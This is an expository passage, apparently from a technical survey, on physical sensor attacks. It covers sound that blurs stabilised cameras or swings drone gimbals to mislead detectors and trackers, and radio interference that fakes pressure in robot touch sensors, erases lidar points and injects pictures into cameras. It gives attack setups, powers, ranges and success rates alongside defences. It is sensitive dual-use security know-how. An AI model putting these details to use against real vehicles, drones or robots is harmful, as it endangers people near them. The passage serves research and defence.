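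For the physical tests, the team fixed a phone to the front of a small self-driving vehicle and drove it on closed roads towards a patch, starting about 15 metres away. They measured the success rate over the best run of consecutive frames, usually 150 (five seconds of video), which leaves out the worse half of a typical ten-second drive. With the sound source 5 centimetres from the camera, the attack hid a stop sign in 100% of these frames and made the detector report a nonexistent one in 86.4%, averaged over patches designed for that detector. When the patches were used against other detectors, the figures were 98.3% and 64.2%.

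Zhu and colleagues then moved the source outside the vehicle. From a following car about a metre away, hiding succeeded in 96.0% of frames and creating in 86.7%. From the roadside, the rates were 93.3% and 91.3%. In a separate test of range, scored on the best 50 frames, hiding worked in every frame at 6 metres and in 70% at 7 metres. The success rate for creating fell from 98% at 5 metres to 48% at 7 metres. The power needed rose from 0.08 watts beside the camera to 40 watts at the roadside.

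The patch rarely took effect without the sound. In tests at three speeds up to 15 kilometres per hour, it did so in 0.6% of frames for hiding objects and 1.1% for creating them. On three road surfaces, the rates were 0.2% and 2.2%. The sound also had little effect without the patch, as the blur hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of frames (5 out of 150).

The apparent conflict between this result and the 98.3% that Ji and colleagues achieved by blur alone is probably due to differences in the test conditions. They calculated a blur for each scene and used about a hundred times as much power, though from twice the distance. They also hid people and cars rather than stop signs, whose plain shape and strong colours may make them easier to recognise when blurred.

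### Blur that nobody has tailored

Most vibration that reaches a camera will not match a calculated pattern. To measure the harm done by blur from such vibration, Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *WIP* (work in progress), recorded video from a stationary drone whose camera hung in a gimbal. They exposed the drone to loudspeaker sound at 98 to 110 decibels and, in another test, to sound from a pulsed laser that burned into its shell. They then estimated the blur in the most blurred frame of each recording and applied it to existing image datasets.

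For YOLOv8, a small and fast detector, mean average precision fell by 41.1% on average. This score combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it finds them. Two detectors with about twenty times as many parameters lost only around 11% and 17% under loudspeaker blur, and louder sound barely increased their losses. The larger detectors may be more robust, but the researchers tested them on different pictures, which could also explain the smaller losses. The researchers also chose the worst frame, so all of these losses are larger than they would be for a typical frame.

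In a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues used a loudspeaker to shake a webcam that had no stabiliser for the sound to mislead. They showed 100 photographs one at a time on a monitor and filmed each for three seconds under steady tones of up to 200 Hz, far below the resonant frequency of a gyroscope. They then ran the video through the object detector YOLOv11.

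The share of confident detections, those scoring at least 0.5, fell by nearly 10% in two narrow bands of low frequencies, where average confidence also fell by over 7%. A low-scoring detection of a nonexistent object lowers this share even when the program finds every real object, so the figure is not the proportion of objects missed. Individual pictures did show all three kinds of error. In one, the program missed bowls and a cup, and in another it identified a traffic light as a person.

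The study presents low frequencies as a way to attack from long range, because low sounds lose less energy in air and bend around obstacles. Both points are correct, but the experiment did not test range, since the webcam was fixed to the loudspeaker. Sound arriving through air would shake the camera much less. At 200 Hz a sound wave is about 1.7 metres long, so the pressure is nearly equal on all sides of a small webcam and the net force on it is small. PhyFuzz, an automated search for unexpected couplings, found no acoustic effect in two cameras without stabilisers, which also suggests that the effect is weak. The webcam result is more relevant to cases where motors shake a camera through the robot's frame.

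### Why blur can add objects

Blur can make an object detector miss real objects and also report ones that aren't there. A detector scores many regions of a picture by how well their edges, colours and textures match patterns it learned from labelled photographs, and reports the regions that score above a threshold. Blur changes how well each region matches, which can push its score below the threshold or above it. In one example from Ji and colleagues, part of a road scene contained nothing of interest, but the detector labelled it a person under slight horizontal blur, a car under heavy horizontal blur and a boat under heavy slanted blur. A human viewer would see no object there in any of the three blurred images.

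Sound-driven blur may be especially likely to create false edges. When a false reading swings back and forth during the exposure, the picture moves fastest in the middle of its path and slowest at the ends. It spends a third of the time in the outermost 13% of the path, so a sharp edge tends to leave two faint copies rather than an even smear. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues suggest that YOLOv11 mistook such pattern-like distortions for features of real objects. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) considers a related cause of failure, a mismatch between the textures a detector has learned and those that appear along the direction of a blur.

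Creating an object is also easier when any road object in any part of the picture will do, because only one region has to cross the detection threshold under one of many blurs. Requiring a particular class removes most of those chances. In simulations by Ji and colleagues, the attack made a car appear in 57.5% to 90.5% of pictures, but a stop sign in only 0.5% to 16.5%. Blur can only rearrange the colours already in the scene, and few scenes have colours that could form a red octagon. Creating objects was somewhat harder at night, which the researchers attributed to large areas of uniformly dark pixels.

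### From a phone's video to a vehicle's behaviour

The camera was a phone in both sets of driving tests. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the built-in camera of a real autonomous vehicle, and that it is "not clear what products today are at risk". The stabiliser attack works only if the vehicle's camera has a stabiliser that relies on an IMU. The vehicle's housing and mounting would also change how much sound reaches that IMU.

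Speed makes a roadside attack harder than the 6-metre result suggests. Because of the Doppler effect, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour receives a tone about 4% higher than the source emits as it approaches, and about 4% lower after it passes. For a sensor whose resonance amplifies vibration 100 times, a tone 4% off the natural frequency is only about an eighth as effective as one that matches it. An attacker would have to keep correcting the tone, and the car would stay within 6 metres of the source for less than a second. Zhu and colleagues recognise the problem, but for safety they limited their attack tests to 15 kilometres per hour. A source hidden in the vehicle avoids the problem, but the attacker needs access to the vehicle beforehand.

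A missed detection also has to last long enough to matter, because vehicles usually track objects from frame to frame and a tracker can bridge a short gap. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, point out that earlier work had tested acoustic blur only on detection in single frames. They studied trackers that carry a learned memory of each object forward. This memory compensates for an isolated bad frame, but once corrupted it can also cause errors in later frames. They simulated the acoustic blur on recorded video, using settings from the earlier camera experiments.

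After the tracker has run, data from lidar, radar or a stored map may conflict with the camera's, and the planning software decides whether to brake. Zhu and colleagues tested only the detector and left the rest of this chain for later work. No experiment described here has made a road vehicle brake, or fail to brake, by blurring its camera with sound. Li and colleagues did mislead a commercial drone's tracking in flight, but they used sound to turn the camera in its gimbal.

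## Sound that turns a camera gimbal and misleads visual tracking

A lens stabiliser moves its lens only slightly, so a false reading can blur the picture but can't redirect the camera. A gimbal turns the whole camera, often by 90 degrees or more, so a false reading can point it in the wrong direction. The software on a drone that follows people uses that camera's picture to decide where to fly.

*Banshee* (Li et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) studies what happens when sound drives such a gimbal. The sound shakes the gyroscope, the gimbal's controller receives a false rotation reading, and the motors correctly carry out its commands to swing the camera the other way. This shifts the whole image. Software that was following one person may then lock on to another, and the drone can follow the wrong person.

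### How a gimbal steadies a camera

A gimbal can turn a camera on up to three axes: yaw (left and right), pitch (up and down) and roll (tilting the horizon). *Design Considerations of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for Aerial Filming* (2022) describes two-axis gimbals as common and simple, but recommends three axes when the drone's movement is limited or the filming is demanding.

The gyroscope in an IMU on the camera measures the camera's rotation, and a controller sets the motors' torque to counter any rotation that wasn't commanded. The controller then uses the next reading to adjust the torque. *Camera Trajectory Generation* (2025), a survey, describes this cycle as a control loop. The general term is *closed-loop control*, in which sensor readings correct the next movement.

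The loop is only as good as its gyroscope. Suppose the camera turns at a true rate ω while sound adds a false rate e. The gyroscope then reports

ω_measured = ω + e

To hold the camera still, the controller drives the measured rate to zero, which gives

ω = −e

The camera now turns at the false rate in the opposite direction, while its gyroscope reads almost zero. A more accurate controller doesn't help, because it makes the camera match the false rate more closely.

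Many controllers also use an accelerometer, which can sense the direction of gravity and so can expose a false tilt. But an accelerometer can't correct a false yaw, because turning a level camera left or right doesn't change the direction of gravity relative to the camera.

### Measuring how a gimbal responds to sound

Li and colleagues tested the built-in gimbals of two commercial drones, an expensive industrial model and a mid-priced consumer one. They fixed a sound source to each gimbal and recorded the movement with a separate motion sensor. Because of aliasing, the camera swung far more slowly than the tone vibrated. They modelled the swing about each axis as

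ω(t) = a A sin(2πf_alias t + φ)

where A is the strength of the sound, f_alias the slow frequency, φ the phase, and a a constant fitted to the measurements. At one resonance of the industrial gimbal, a was 2.63 for yaw but only 0.27 for pitch and for roll. The straight-line relation between sound strength and movement explained 99.7% of the variation on average.

The two gimbals were most vulnerable on different axes. In the simulations based on these tests, the industrial gimbal could reach 2.35 radians per second (about 135 degrees per second) in yaw. The consumer gimbal could reach 2.92 radians per second in pitch but only 0.21 in yaw. There is less evidence for the consumer gimbal's figures, because Li and colleagues measured which tones moved it but adjusted the strength of the movement directly in simulation. The conference's reviewers, whose concerns appear at the end of the paper,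 doubted that every commercial gimbal would have one clearly dominant axis.

The researchers adjusted the sound in response to the gimbal's observed movement so that most of the rotation went one way instead of back and forth. In 100 trials at two sound strengths, the camera consistently turned in the chosen direction. But it turns in surges, and in the ideal version of this model its average speed is about 64% of the peak.

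The camera's starting direction made little difference because the gyroscope turns with the camera, and the controller calculates which motors will oppose the reported rotation relative to the camera. A false yaw reading therefore moves the picture sideways wherever the camera points, which makes the effect on the tracking software easier to predict.

### How a tracker follows one object

An object detector processes each frame separately. It may find two people in one frame and two in the next, but it doesn't match them across frames. A tracker does that, and most trackers rely on objects moving only a little between frames.

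SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, introduced, matches objects by their movement. For each object, it stores the position, size and speed of the box around it. It then assumes that the speed stays constant and predicts where the box will be in the next frame. Finally, it compares the predicted boxes with those the detector finds, and chooses the set of matches with the greatest total overlap. The measure of overlap is

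IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

or "intersection over union". It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. SORT rejects matches below a minimum overlap, and in the original tests it dropped an object after a single frame without a match. It ignores what the object looks like. Its motion model is also, in the paper's words, "independent of other objects and camera motion", so a turn of the camera looks the same to it as a movement of everything in the scene.

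Other trackers rely on appearance. SiamRPN, described in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2018), stores a picture of the target as a template and compares it with part of each new frame. This search area is centred on the target's last known position and is typically about four times the size of its last bounding box. *Robust Instance Tracking via Uncertainty Flow* (2020) explains that a related tracker, SiamMask, lowers a candidate's score if its size has changed or if it is far from the target's last position, so the tracker doesn't always choose the best visual match. An older tracker, KCF, described in *High-Speed Tracking with Kernelized Correlation Filters* (Henriques, Caseiro and colleagues, 2014), trains a classifier to tell the target from its surroundings. It also searches only near the last position.

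A sudden turn of the camera disrupts both methods. At 2.35 radians per second and 30 frames per second, the view turns 2.35/30 = 0.078 radians, or about 4.5 degrees, between frames. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this moves everything near the middle of the picture by about 78 pixels. If one person's box is 60 pixels wide and a second person is 78 pixels to the right, a swing of the camera to the right puts the second person where SORT predicted the first would be. The first person's new box no longer overlaps the predicted one, so SORT matches the wrong box. In SiamRPN, the first person may leave the search area, or score lower because of their distance from its centre, while the second moves to the centre.

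A steady turn would do less harm to SORT, which would soon estimate the apparent speed and include it in its predictions, but the surges keep changing that speed. The reviewers considered this part of the mechanism poorly understood, since the experiments don't show how much of the failure comes from the back-and-forth movement and how much from the accumulated drift.

### Simulated attacks on five trackers

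The attack needs a decoy, a second person or vehicle near the one the drone is following. A computer outside the drone, with no access to its video or software, observes the scene, estimates what the drone's camera sees, and runs a substitute for the drone's tracker. It uses this substitute to choose the camera movement most likely to shift the tracking box to the decoy.

Li and colleagues tested this idea in a simulator that ran real drone flight software. They moved the camera according to the fitted model rather than simulating sound, and added random errors as large as those in the physical measurements. The drone followed pedestrians from a height of 10 metres and vehicles from 25 metres. A decoy pedestrian stayed 1 to 2 metres from the target, and a decoy vehicle drove in the next lane.

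A trial counted as a switch if the tracking box contained the decoy's centre for at least ten consecutive frames and stayed on the decoy until the end. It counted as a loss if the box overlapped neither the target nor the decoy. Each case had 108 trials, half with pedestrians and half with vehicles. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of trials with a switch, then the share with a switch or a loss.

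| Tracker | Attack, industrial gimbal | Attack, consumer gimbal | No attack | Strong, gusty wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 59.3% / 94.4% | 55.6% / 96.3% | 11.1% / 24% | 0% / 75% |
| UCMCTrack | 68.5% / 92.6% | 61.1% / 87.0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 6% |
| KCF | 70.3% / 94.4% | 72.2% / 87.5% | 0% / 0% | 17.6% / 17.6% |
| SiamRPN | 83.3% / 88.9% | 90.2% / 93.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DaSiamRPN | 92.6% / 98.1% | 97.2% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

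Overall, the attack corrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials, with a switch in 75.0% and a loss in 18.6%. However, the combined figures in the table average 93.2%.

Most of the trackers rarely switched without an attack, but KCF switched in 17.6% of the windy trials and SORT in 11.1% of the undisturbed ones, so Li and colleagues' description of such switching as negligible does not fit those two. Wind alone also made SORT lose its target in three-quarters of trials. For SORT, the attack therefore differs from wind more in where the box ends up than in how often tracking is disrupted.

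The decoy had to lie roughly in the direction in which the gimbal could turn fastest, so a gimbal that mainly yaws needs a decoy to the left or right of the target. SiamRPN switched to the decoy much less often as the distance between target and decoy grew, because the decoy was more likely to remain outside the search area. SORT, which has no fixed search area, still switched at larger distances, but it needed a longer disturbance than SiamRPN, for which one second was often enough. The appearance-based trackers switched more often when target and decoy were dressed alike.

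These results also depend on the attacker guessing the right kind of tracker. In the main tests, the substitute was the same kind as the tracker under attack. A movement-based substitute worked much less well against an appearance-based tracker, and vice versa.

### Bench tests and flight tests

The physical experiments used only the industrial drone. Li and colleagues report that the attack disrupted tracking in 95.5% of 110 trials, but 100 of those trials took place on a bench.

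| Test | Trials | Switched | Switched or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench, sound source fixed to the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| Bench, sound through air | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| In flight, sound source fixed to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 80% |

In the bench test, the drone stood on a platform about 1.5 metres high and filmed two pedestrians roughly 3 metres apart. A separate small computer ran each of the five trackers for ten trials with each sound source. In the flight test, the drone hovered at about 5 metres and used its built-in tracker, whose design the researchers did not know. The flight test was therefore more realistic, but ten trials leave wide uncertainty. For six switches in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%.

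In bench tests, airborne sound worked as well as direct contact, and Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need physical access to the drone. However, the loudspeaker was only about 10 centimetres below the gimbal, where it produced around 110 decibels. With the usual loss over distance, it would produce about 90 decibels at 1 metre, a tenth of the sound pressure. The researchers suggest that long-range loudspeakers or laser-driven vibration could extend the range beyond 100 metres, but they tested neither, and they did not move a flying drone's camera with airborne sound.

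The reviewers also noted that the study used few targets, controlled scenes and a nearby sound source, and they advised interpreting the flight results only within those conditions. Li and colleagues leave crowded scenes, where the box might land on any of several bystanders, to future work.

### From a tracking box to a flight path

The flight tests measured which person the tracker followed, but not where the drone then flew. Evidence of how tracking affects flight comes from an attack that uses no sound. *FlyTrap*, by Xie, Fakih and colleagues, explains that a following drone moves to keep the tracking box near the centre of the picture and uses the box's size to judge its distance from the person. If the box shrinks, the drone responds as if the person were walking away and flies closer.

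A pattern printed on an umbrella made trackers draw too small a box around the person holding it. In closed-loop tests with two of the tracking models, the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella in every trial. Two commercial drones came that close in 60% and 80% of trials. A third never did, though it came within 6 metres in 30% of trials.

An error in the tracking box can therefore change the route of a real drone. After a switch caused by sound, the box would surround a real person of ordinary size, so the same steering rules would make the drone follow that person at its usual distance. Only the drone's choice of person would look abnormal. Li and colleagues found that the tracker's confidence stayed much the same before and after a switch, so it can't be used to detect one.

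### Why robust trackers held on to the wrong target

Two of the five trackers include features for difficult video. UCMCTrack accounts for camera movement, and DaSiamRPN is designed to ignore objects that resemble the target. Neither resisted the attack, and both switched to the decoy more often than the simpler trackers of the same kind. Some of these differences are small. UCMCTrack's switching rate exceeded SORT's by only 9.2 and 5.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation across three repeated runs was 3.5 to 10.3 points, depending on the tracker. The results support the claim that the robust designs did no better, but they are weak evidence that the designs did worse.

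Yi, Luo and colleagues (2023) recognised that matching boxes by overlap fails when a camera shakes or the frame rate is low, because an object's old and new boxes may not touch. Their tracker, *UCMCTrack*, instead projects each box on to the ground and measures its distance from the predicted position, relative to the expected error. It treats camera movement as random acceleration, with an assumed size that stays fixed throughout the video. This tolerance lets it keep tracking when every object jumps. But if the decoy has landed on the predicted position, the tracker accepts it as the closest match. Under attack, UCMCTrack lost its target in about a quarter of trials, compared with 35% to 41% for SORT.

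DaSiamRPN, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking*, designed, keeps a record of similar-looking objects, or distractors. It scores each candidate roughly as

score = similarity to the target − weight × average similarity to the distractors

and updates both parts as the video continues. This works well while the chosen object is the right one. After a switch, the decoy's appearance starts to enter the target template. The real target, which still looks much like that template, can then enter the list of distractors, and its score falls. Li and colleagues did not examine the tracker's memory to confirm this, but it would explain why the switch lasts. DaSiamRPN can also widen its search when its score drops, but a confident match to the decoy gives it no reason to do so.

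For a designer, losing the target may be a better failure than switching to another one, because the software can detect that it has no match and make the drone hover or request help from its operator. After a switch, the software still has a clear target, so the drone keeps following the wrong one.

### Frame rate and other defences

Li and colleagues found that raising the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second reduced the attack's success, most of all against appearance-based trackers. At 2.35 radians per second, the view turns only 2.2 degrees between frames at 60 frames per second, half as far as at 30. In the earlier example, the picture moves 39 pixels instead of 78, so the person's 60-pixel box still overlaps its old position, with an IoU of (60 − 39)/(60 + 39), or about 0.21.

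The tracker must keep up with the camera to gain this benefit. Li and colleagues list speeds of 20 to 49 frames per second for four of the five trackers and more than 60 for the fifth, KCF. In their bench tests, DaSiamRPN ran at 7.5 frames per second. At that rate, a camera turning at 2.35 radians per second moves 18 degrees between frames. DaSiamRPN's switching rates of 90% and 100% on the bench may therefore be due as much to the slow computer as to the tracker's design.

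A tracker that searches the whole frame doesn't depend on the target's last position. *GlobalTrack* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2019) searches each frame independently, so an error in one frame doesn't carry over to the next. It ran at only about 6 frames per second on a graphics processor of the time, and it could still confuse two people who look alike. Li and colleagues didn't include it in their tests.

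A tracker can also address the false jump directly by estimating how far the background has moved between frames and shifting its predictions by the same amount. According to Li and colleagues, this method, called *camera motion compensation*, lowers the attack's success, especially by turning switches into losses, but does not stop it. It also takes a lot of computing power, so Yi and colleagues wanted to avoid calculating it for every frame.

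Soundproofing the gimbal's gyroscope or redesigning its electronics would act before the false reading reaches the controller, but Li and colleagues consider both impractical for drones already in use. They are also doubtful about detectors that predict IMU readings from a model of the vehicle's motion, because a gimbal's friction and nonlinear controller make its movement hard to model, and few gimbals have spare sensors for comparison.

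A more practical check is to compare the gyroscope's reading with *visual odometry*, which estimates the camera's movement from the way the scene shifts in the picture. Normally, the two agree. During an attack, the picture shows the camera turning while the control loop holds the gyroscope's reading near zero. The check needs no new hardware and can run alongside the stabiliser, although an attacker who could also manipulate the picture might evade it.

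Once the software detects a conflict, it can limit how fast the gimbal turns. Li and colleagues observed that a lower limit reduced the attack's success, as expected from the geometry. The limit also slows stabilisation and worsens tracking of fast targets, so they propose it as a temporary recovery mode, with hovering or landing as the alternative.

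## Radio interference and laser light in cameras, lidar, touch sensors and microphones

Radio waves produce a voltage directly in a sensor's wiring, and this adds to the voltage that represents the measurement. They can therefore disturb many sensors that sound does not affect, because sound works by moving one of a sensor's parts. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference and found that experiments had already disturbed almost every common type of sensor. Laser light affects fewer types but can work from much further away.

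### Wires and loops as antennas

A radio wave consists of an electric and a magnetic field that reverse direction millions or billions of times a second. The electric field pushes the electrons in a wire back and forth. The magnetic field acts on loops, and every circuit contains loops because current has to flow out and back again. By Faraday's law, the voltage around a loop equals the rate at which the magnetic field through it changes. For a field of peak strength B that alternates at frequency f through a loop of area A, the peak voltage is

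V = 2πf A B

A 50-watt transmitter radiating a one-gigahertz wave equally in all directions produces roughly 20 millivolts in a conducting loop of 1 square centimetre 6 metres away. At that distance, the wave's magnetic field is more than a thousand times weaker than the Earth's, but the Earth's field produces no voltage in the loop because it doesn't change. A metal casing would reduce the 20 millivolts, often by a large factor.

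*GhostTac* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot touch sensors, and *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study of lidar, both use the rule of thumb that a straight wire responds strongly to wavelengths between 2 and 50 times its own length. For a 10-centimetre wire, that is 20 centimetres to 5 metres. The best frequency within this range is hard to predict, so researchers try one frequency after another on a sample of the device. The same wires and loops also pick up interference from a robot's own motor cables.

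### How a fast wave becomes a steady offset

Rectification comes from the nonlinearity of real amplifiers. A simple model of an amplifier's response is

v_out = a₁v + a₂v²

where a₁ and a₂ are constants. For an incoming wave v = V cos(2πft), the identity cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 gives

a₂V² cos²(2πft) = a₂V²/2 + (a₂V²/2) cos(4πft)

A filter after the amplifier removes the alternating parts at the original frequency and at twice that frequency. The constant part, a₂V²/2, passes through as a genuine measurement would. Doubling the amplitude quadruples this constant part, as it does the offset that loud sound leaves in a motion sensor.

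The squared term comes from the amplifier's transistors. In a common type of transistor, the current rises exponentially with the input voltage, so the positive half of a wave adds more current than the negative half takes away. For a wave of amplitude V, the average current rises by a fraction of about V²/(4V_T²), where V_T is a constant of about 25 millivolts at room temperature. The increase is about 4% at 10 millivolts and 16% at 20 millivolts, although feedback within the amplifier can reduce it.

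Away from the antenna, doubling the distance halves a radio wave's strength, so the offset, which is proportional to the square of that strength, falls to a quarter. Doubling the distance only halves a false reading caused by sound, as long as the sensor isn't overloaded. If the radio wave's strength varies slowly, the offset varies with it, which is how Foo Kune and colleagues put speech into microphones by radio.

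### False pressure on a robot's fingers

Many robot hands measure their grip with tactile sensors on the fingers and palm. The usual design is a grid of crossed electrodes with a pressure-sensitive layer between them. In the resistive type, pressing on a crossing point lowers its electrical resistance R. The sensor applies a voltage V_in to one electrode, and an amplifier connected to the crossing electrode produces

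V_out = −(R_f/R) V_in

where R_f is a fixed resistance. More pressure means a lower R and a larger output, which a processor converts into a force.

The sensor scans the whole grid by applying the voltage to the electrodes in one direction, one at a time, and reading all the electrodes that cross each one. An 8-by-14 grid can therefore measure pressure in 112 places with only 22 electrodes. But the processor locates a touch partly by when its signal arrives, so an extra voltage at a particular moment looks like pressure at a particular place.

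Wang and colleagues tested where interference could enter a sensor by holding a magnetic probe near each of four parts, with foil over the other three. Only the electrode grid and the data line were affected. Interference in the grid shifted the force reading by a steady amount, while interference in the data line corrupted the messages to the computer.

The output could shift up or down, depending on the frequency. The researchers attribute this to stray capacitance and inductance, which put the current out of step with the voltage by an angle φ that varies with frequency. In their model, the offset is proportional to −P cos(2φ), where P is the power the circuit picks up. When φ is near zero, the wave raises the transistor's average current and the output falls. When φ is near 90 degrees, charge builds up at the transistor's input and reduces the current, so the output rises. At 45 degrees,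 the model predicts no offset.

They then fed interference directly into a single-transistor circuit and measured an offset of +0.13 volts at one frequency and −0.27 volts at another. An amplifier chip common in tactile sensors also gave offsets in both directions. These tests confirm that the offset's direction depends on frequency, but are weaker evidence that the angle φ is the reason.

The researchers could choose where the false pressure appeared by timing the interference to the sensor's scan. Longer bursts covered a wider area. When the bursts repeated slightly faster or slower than the scan, the false pressure crept across the grid, as pressure from a slipping object would. The researchers could control its position along only one axis, because the sensor reads a group of electrodes at once and the whole group picks up the interference.

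The researchers tested 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers, including five built into two robot hands. Fourteen were resistive, and one was capacitive, a type that measures stored charge. In the laboratory, interference could raise or lower the readings of all 15 and cut off the data from 13. On the 12 sensors with a two-dimensional grid, the researchers could also control the position, width and movement of the false pressure.

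A sensor counted as affected if the shift exceeded its normal noise, so "15 out of 15" includes effects of very different sizes. The interference could lower one sensor's readings by an average of only 3 grams per sensing point, while it raised another's by more than 100 kilograms. The amplifier could deliver up to 50 watts, but for 13 of the sensors the researchers used only about a hundredth of the input power needed for its maximum output.

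The loss of data could outlast the interference. One sensor module worked again after a software restart. One of the hands briefly reported 65,535 grams, the largest number that 16 bits can hold, then reported zero until the researchers restarted the hardware.

### Crushed cups and dropped bottles

In task tests, Wang and colleagues mounted a robotic hand on a robot arm and programmed it to keep the measured force within set limits. When interference lowered the reading, the hand squeezed harder, deforming a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. It loosened its grip when interference raised the reading, dropping glass bottles and an infusion device. Both effects occurred in all ten trials.

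Small errors were enough because they added up across the sensor. For the hand to visibly squeeze a plastic bottle, the total error had to exceed 2,240 grams, an average of 20 grams for each of the palm sensor's 112 points. For the hand to drop the bottle, the average had to exceed only 7 grams.

Another test targeted a program that detects slipping by tracking the centre of pressure:

x_c = Σ p_i x_i / Σ p_i

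where p_i is the force at point i and x_i is that point's position. A persistent drift of the centre indicates a slip. Suppose an object presses on column 3 with 100 grams and interference adds a false 100 grams on column 7. The centre moves to column 5 although the object has stayed still. Without interference, the program correctly classified 10 firm grips and 10 slips. With it, the program reported slips that weren't happening and missed real ones, consistently over 10 repetitions of each test.

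The researchers also slid a small sensor over four materials and had a neural network identify each one from the changes in pressure. Interference changed the result for all four. This demonstration is the weakest of the three, because the network was trained on only 64 recordings and its output may have been easy to change.

With a compact antenna at the highest power, Wang and colleagues could cut off the palm sensor's data from up to 40 centimetres away. Aim mattered little at 10 centimetres, where the attack still worked with the antenna pointed up to 60 degrees too high or too low. Even when pointed 90 degrees to the side, the antenna added 310 grams to the sensor's reading.

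With a larger, more directional antenna, the attack made the hand squeeze a bottle from 3 metres away. The error at that distance was 426 grams per point, and 6 to 10 points touched the bottle, for a total of about 2.6 to 4.3 kilograms. By the inverse-square rule, the total at 4 metres would be between 1.4 and 2.4 kilograms, mostly below what the squeeze required, so 3 metres was probably close to the limit for that equipment. The attack also worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall.

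The grasping controller relied on touch alone. A robot that also had a camera on the cup might detect it buckling, but Wang and colleagues point out that robots depend most on touch where their cameras can't see.

### Lidar that loses points or shuts itself down

Most earlier attacks on lidar used lasers. Jin and colleagues used radio waves instead, which can enter through circuits that have nothing to do with light. For a pulse that leaves at time t₀ and returns at time t₁, the lidar calculates the distance as

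R = c(t₁ − t₀)/2

where c is the speed of light. An error of only 0.67 billionths of a second changes the result by 10 centimetres.

Weak interference in the receiving circuit added to the echo and shifted its peak, causing distance errors of up to about 10 centimetres, compared with 4 centimetres in an earlier study. A slight change in frequency could completely alter the pattern of errors, because the lidar's converter sampled the interference too slowly and aliasing gave it a different form at each frequency. The errors alone did little harm. Five object detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision when the researchers added simulated errors of this size to recorded road scenes.

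Stronger interference erased points altogether. At some frequencies, the points returned gradually as the researchers lowered the power, which suggests that the interference had been overwhelming the receiver. At others, they returned all at once, probably because the lidar's own fault detection had discarded measurements until its internal readings returned to normal. The internal temperature reading, normally about 40 °C, had been jumping between −200 and 150 °C, and some voltage readings were also wrong.

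Interference with the motor had a more lasting effect. A small optical sensor monitors how fast the lidar's scanning head turns. Under interference, the reported speed dropped from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the lidar switched itself off and stayed off until the researchers restarted it. The speed reading was probably false. The same interference also disturbed a separate speed sensor of the same type. Shutting down is a sensible response to a real fault, since a stalled laser could shine into someone's eye.

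They could also create false points by making the interference resemble echoes. They added more than 16,000 false points to one lidar's output, about five times as many as earlier laser attacks had, and in another test they arranged the points in the shape of a pedestrian. Radio waves reach the lidar's circuit throughout its rotation, whereas a laser can affect only the part of the scan in which the lidar faces it.

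All five lidar models tested lost points, although three lost only some. Four showed distance errors. Only two older models switched off, which may mean newer ones handle faults better.

In the outdoor tests, the attack used a 50-watt amplifier to hide a car from an object detector. It worked from any direction within 1.5 metres of the lidar, and from up to 5.5 metres away when the antenna was within about 5 degrees of the line between the lidar and the car. Switching a lidar off required an antenna 30 to 50 centimetres away, depending on the model.

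Jin and colleagues also tested their attack on a vehicle moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. They hid their own car in 87.2% of 500 frames while driving it close to the target. Attacks from the roadside, within 4 metres, succeeded in 83.5% of 200 frames. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the frames are far from independent. They have not tested the attack on a commercial autonomous vehicle, whose other sensors might make up for the missing points.

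### Stripes and false pictures in cameras

The effect on a camera depends partly on its image chip. In a charge-coupled device (CCD), the pixels pass their charge along to a shared output, and a long chain of analogue electronics then amplifies and digitises it. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic showed in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) that interference could change chosen parts of the picture. They suspected that the CCD design was responsible, and tested two chips of a different type, complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS), to support this.

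The changes in that work were noticeable only in the dark, but in *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added recognisable pictures to camera images under normal light. They believe the camera's analogue chain acts as the antenna. A simple wave produces stripes, because the camera reads its pixels row by row and aliasing turns the wave into a slow variation in brightness.

A camera that takes 50 pictures a second, each with 500 rows, reads 25,000 rows a second. In such a camera, an aliased wave of 500 Hz rises and falls ten times during each picture and leaves ten horizontal stripes. A wave faster than 25,000 Hz rises and falls within a single row, so its stripes are vertical or slanted. Ren and colleagues could draw shapes instead of stripes by varying the strength of the interference as the camera read its pixels. They could also tint the picture by brightening only some pixels,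 because neighbouring pixels sit behind filters of different colours.

The attack worked on all 15 cameras tested, each in its original metal case. On a scale from 0 to 255, the interference could raise brightness by as much as 156 in cameras with analogue output and 103 in those with digital output. Injecting false fires and hiding real ones reduced the accuracy of fire-detection programs from 77–83% to 15–21%. In 60 dark scenes, three object detectors found all the injected people and nearly all the injected cars.

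The cameras in these applications faced a monitor in a shielded chamber, with the antenna 7 centimetres away. In a separate test, the effect weakened steadily as the researchers moved the antenna out to 60 centimetres. Köhler and colleagues also note that CMOS chips have almost entirely replaced CCDs in consumer devices and autonomous vehicles. The results therefore matter for robots mainly where specialised CCD cameras remain, as in some industrial inspection.

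### Interference in the data links of cameras and drones

In CMOS cameras, researchers have often targeted the cable that carries the digital picture from the chip to the processor. A digital input registers a voltage below some threshold as 0 and one above it as 1, so interference flips a bit only if it is strong enough to push the voltage across the threshold. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) exploited this link in *GlitchHiker* and also did a preliminary study of whether an attacker could produce specific changes.

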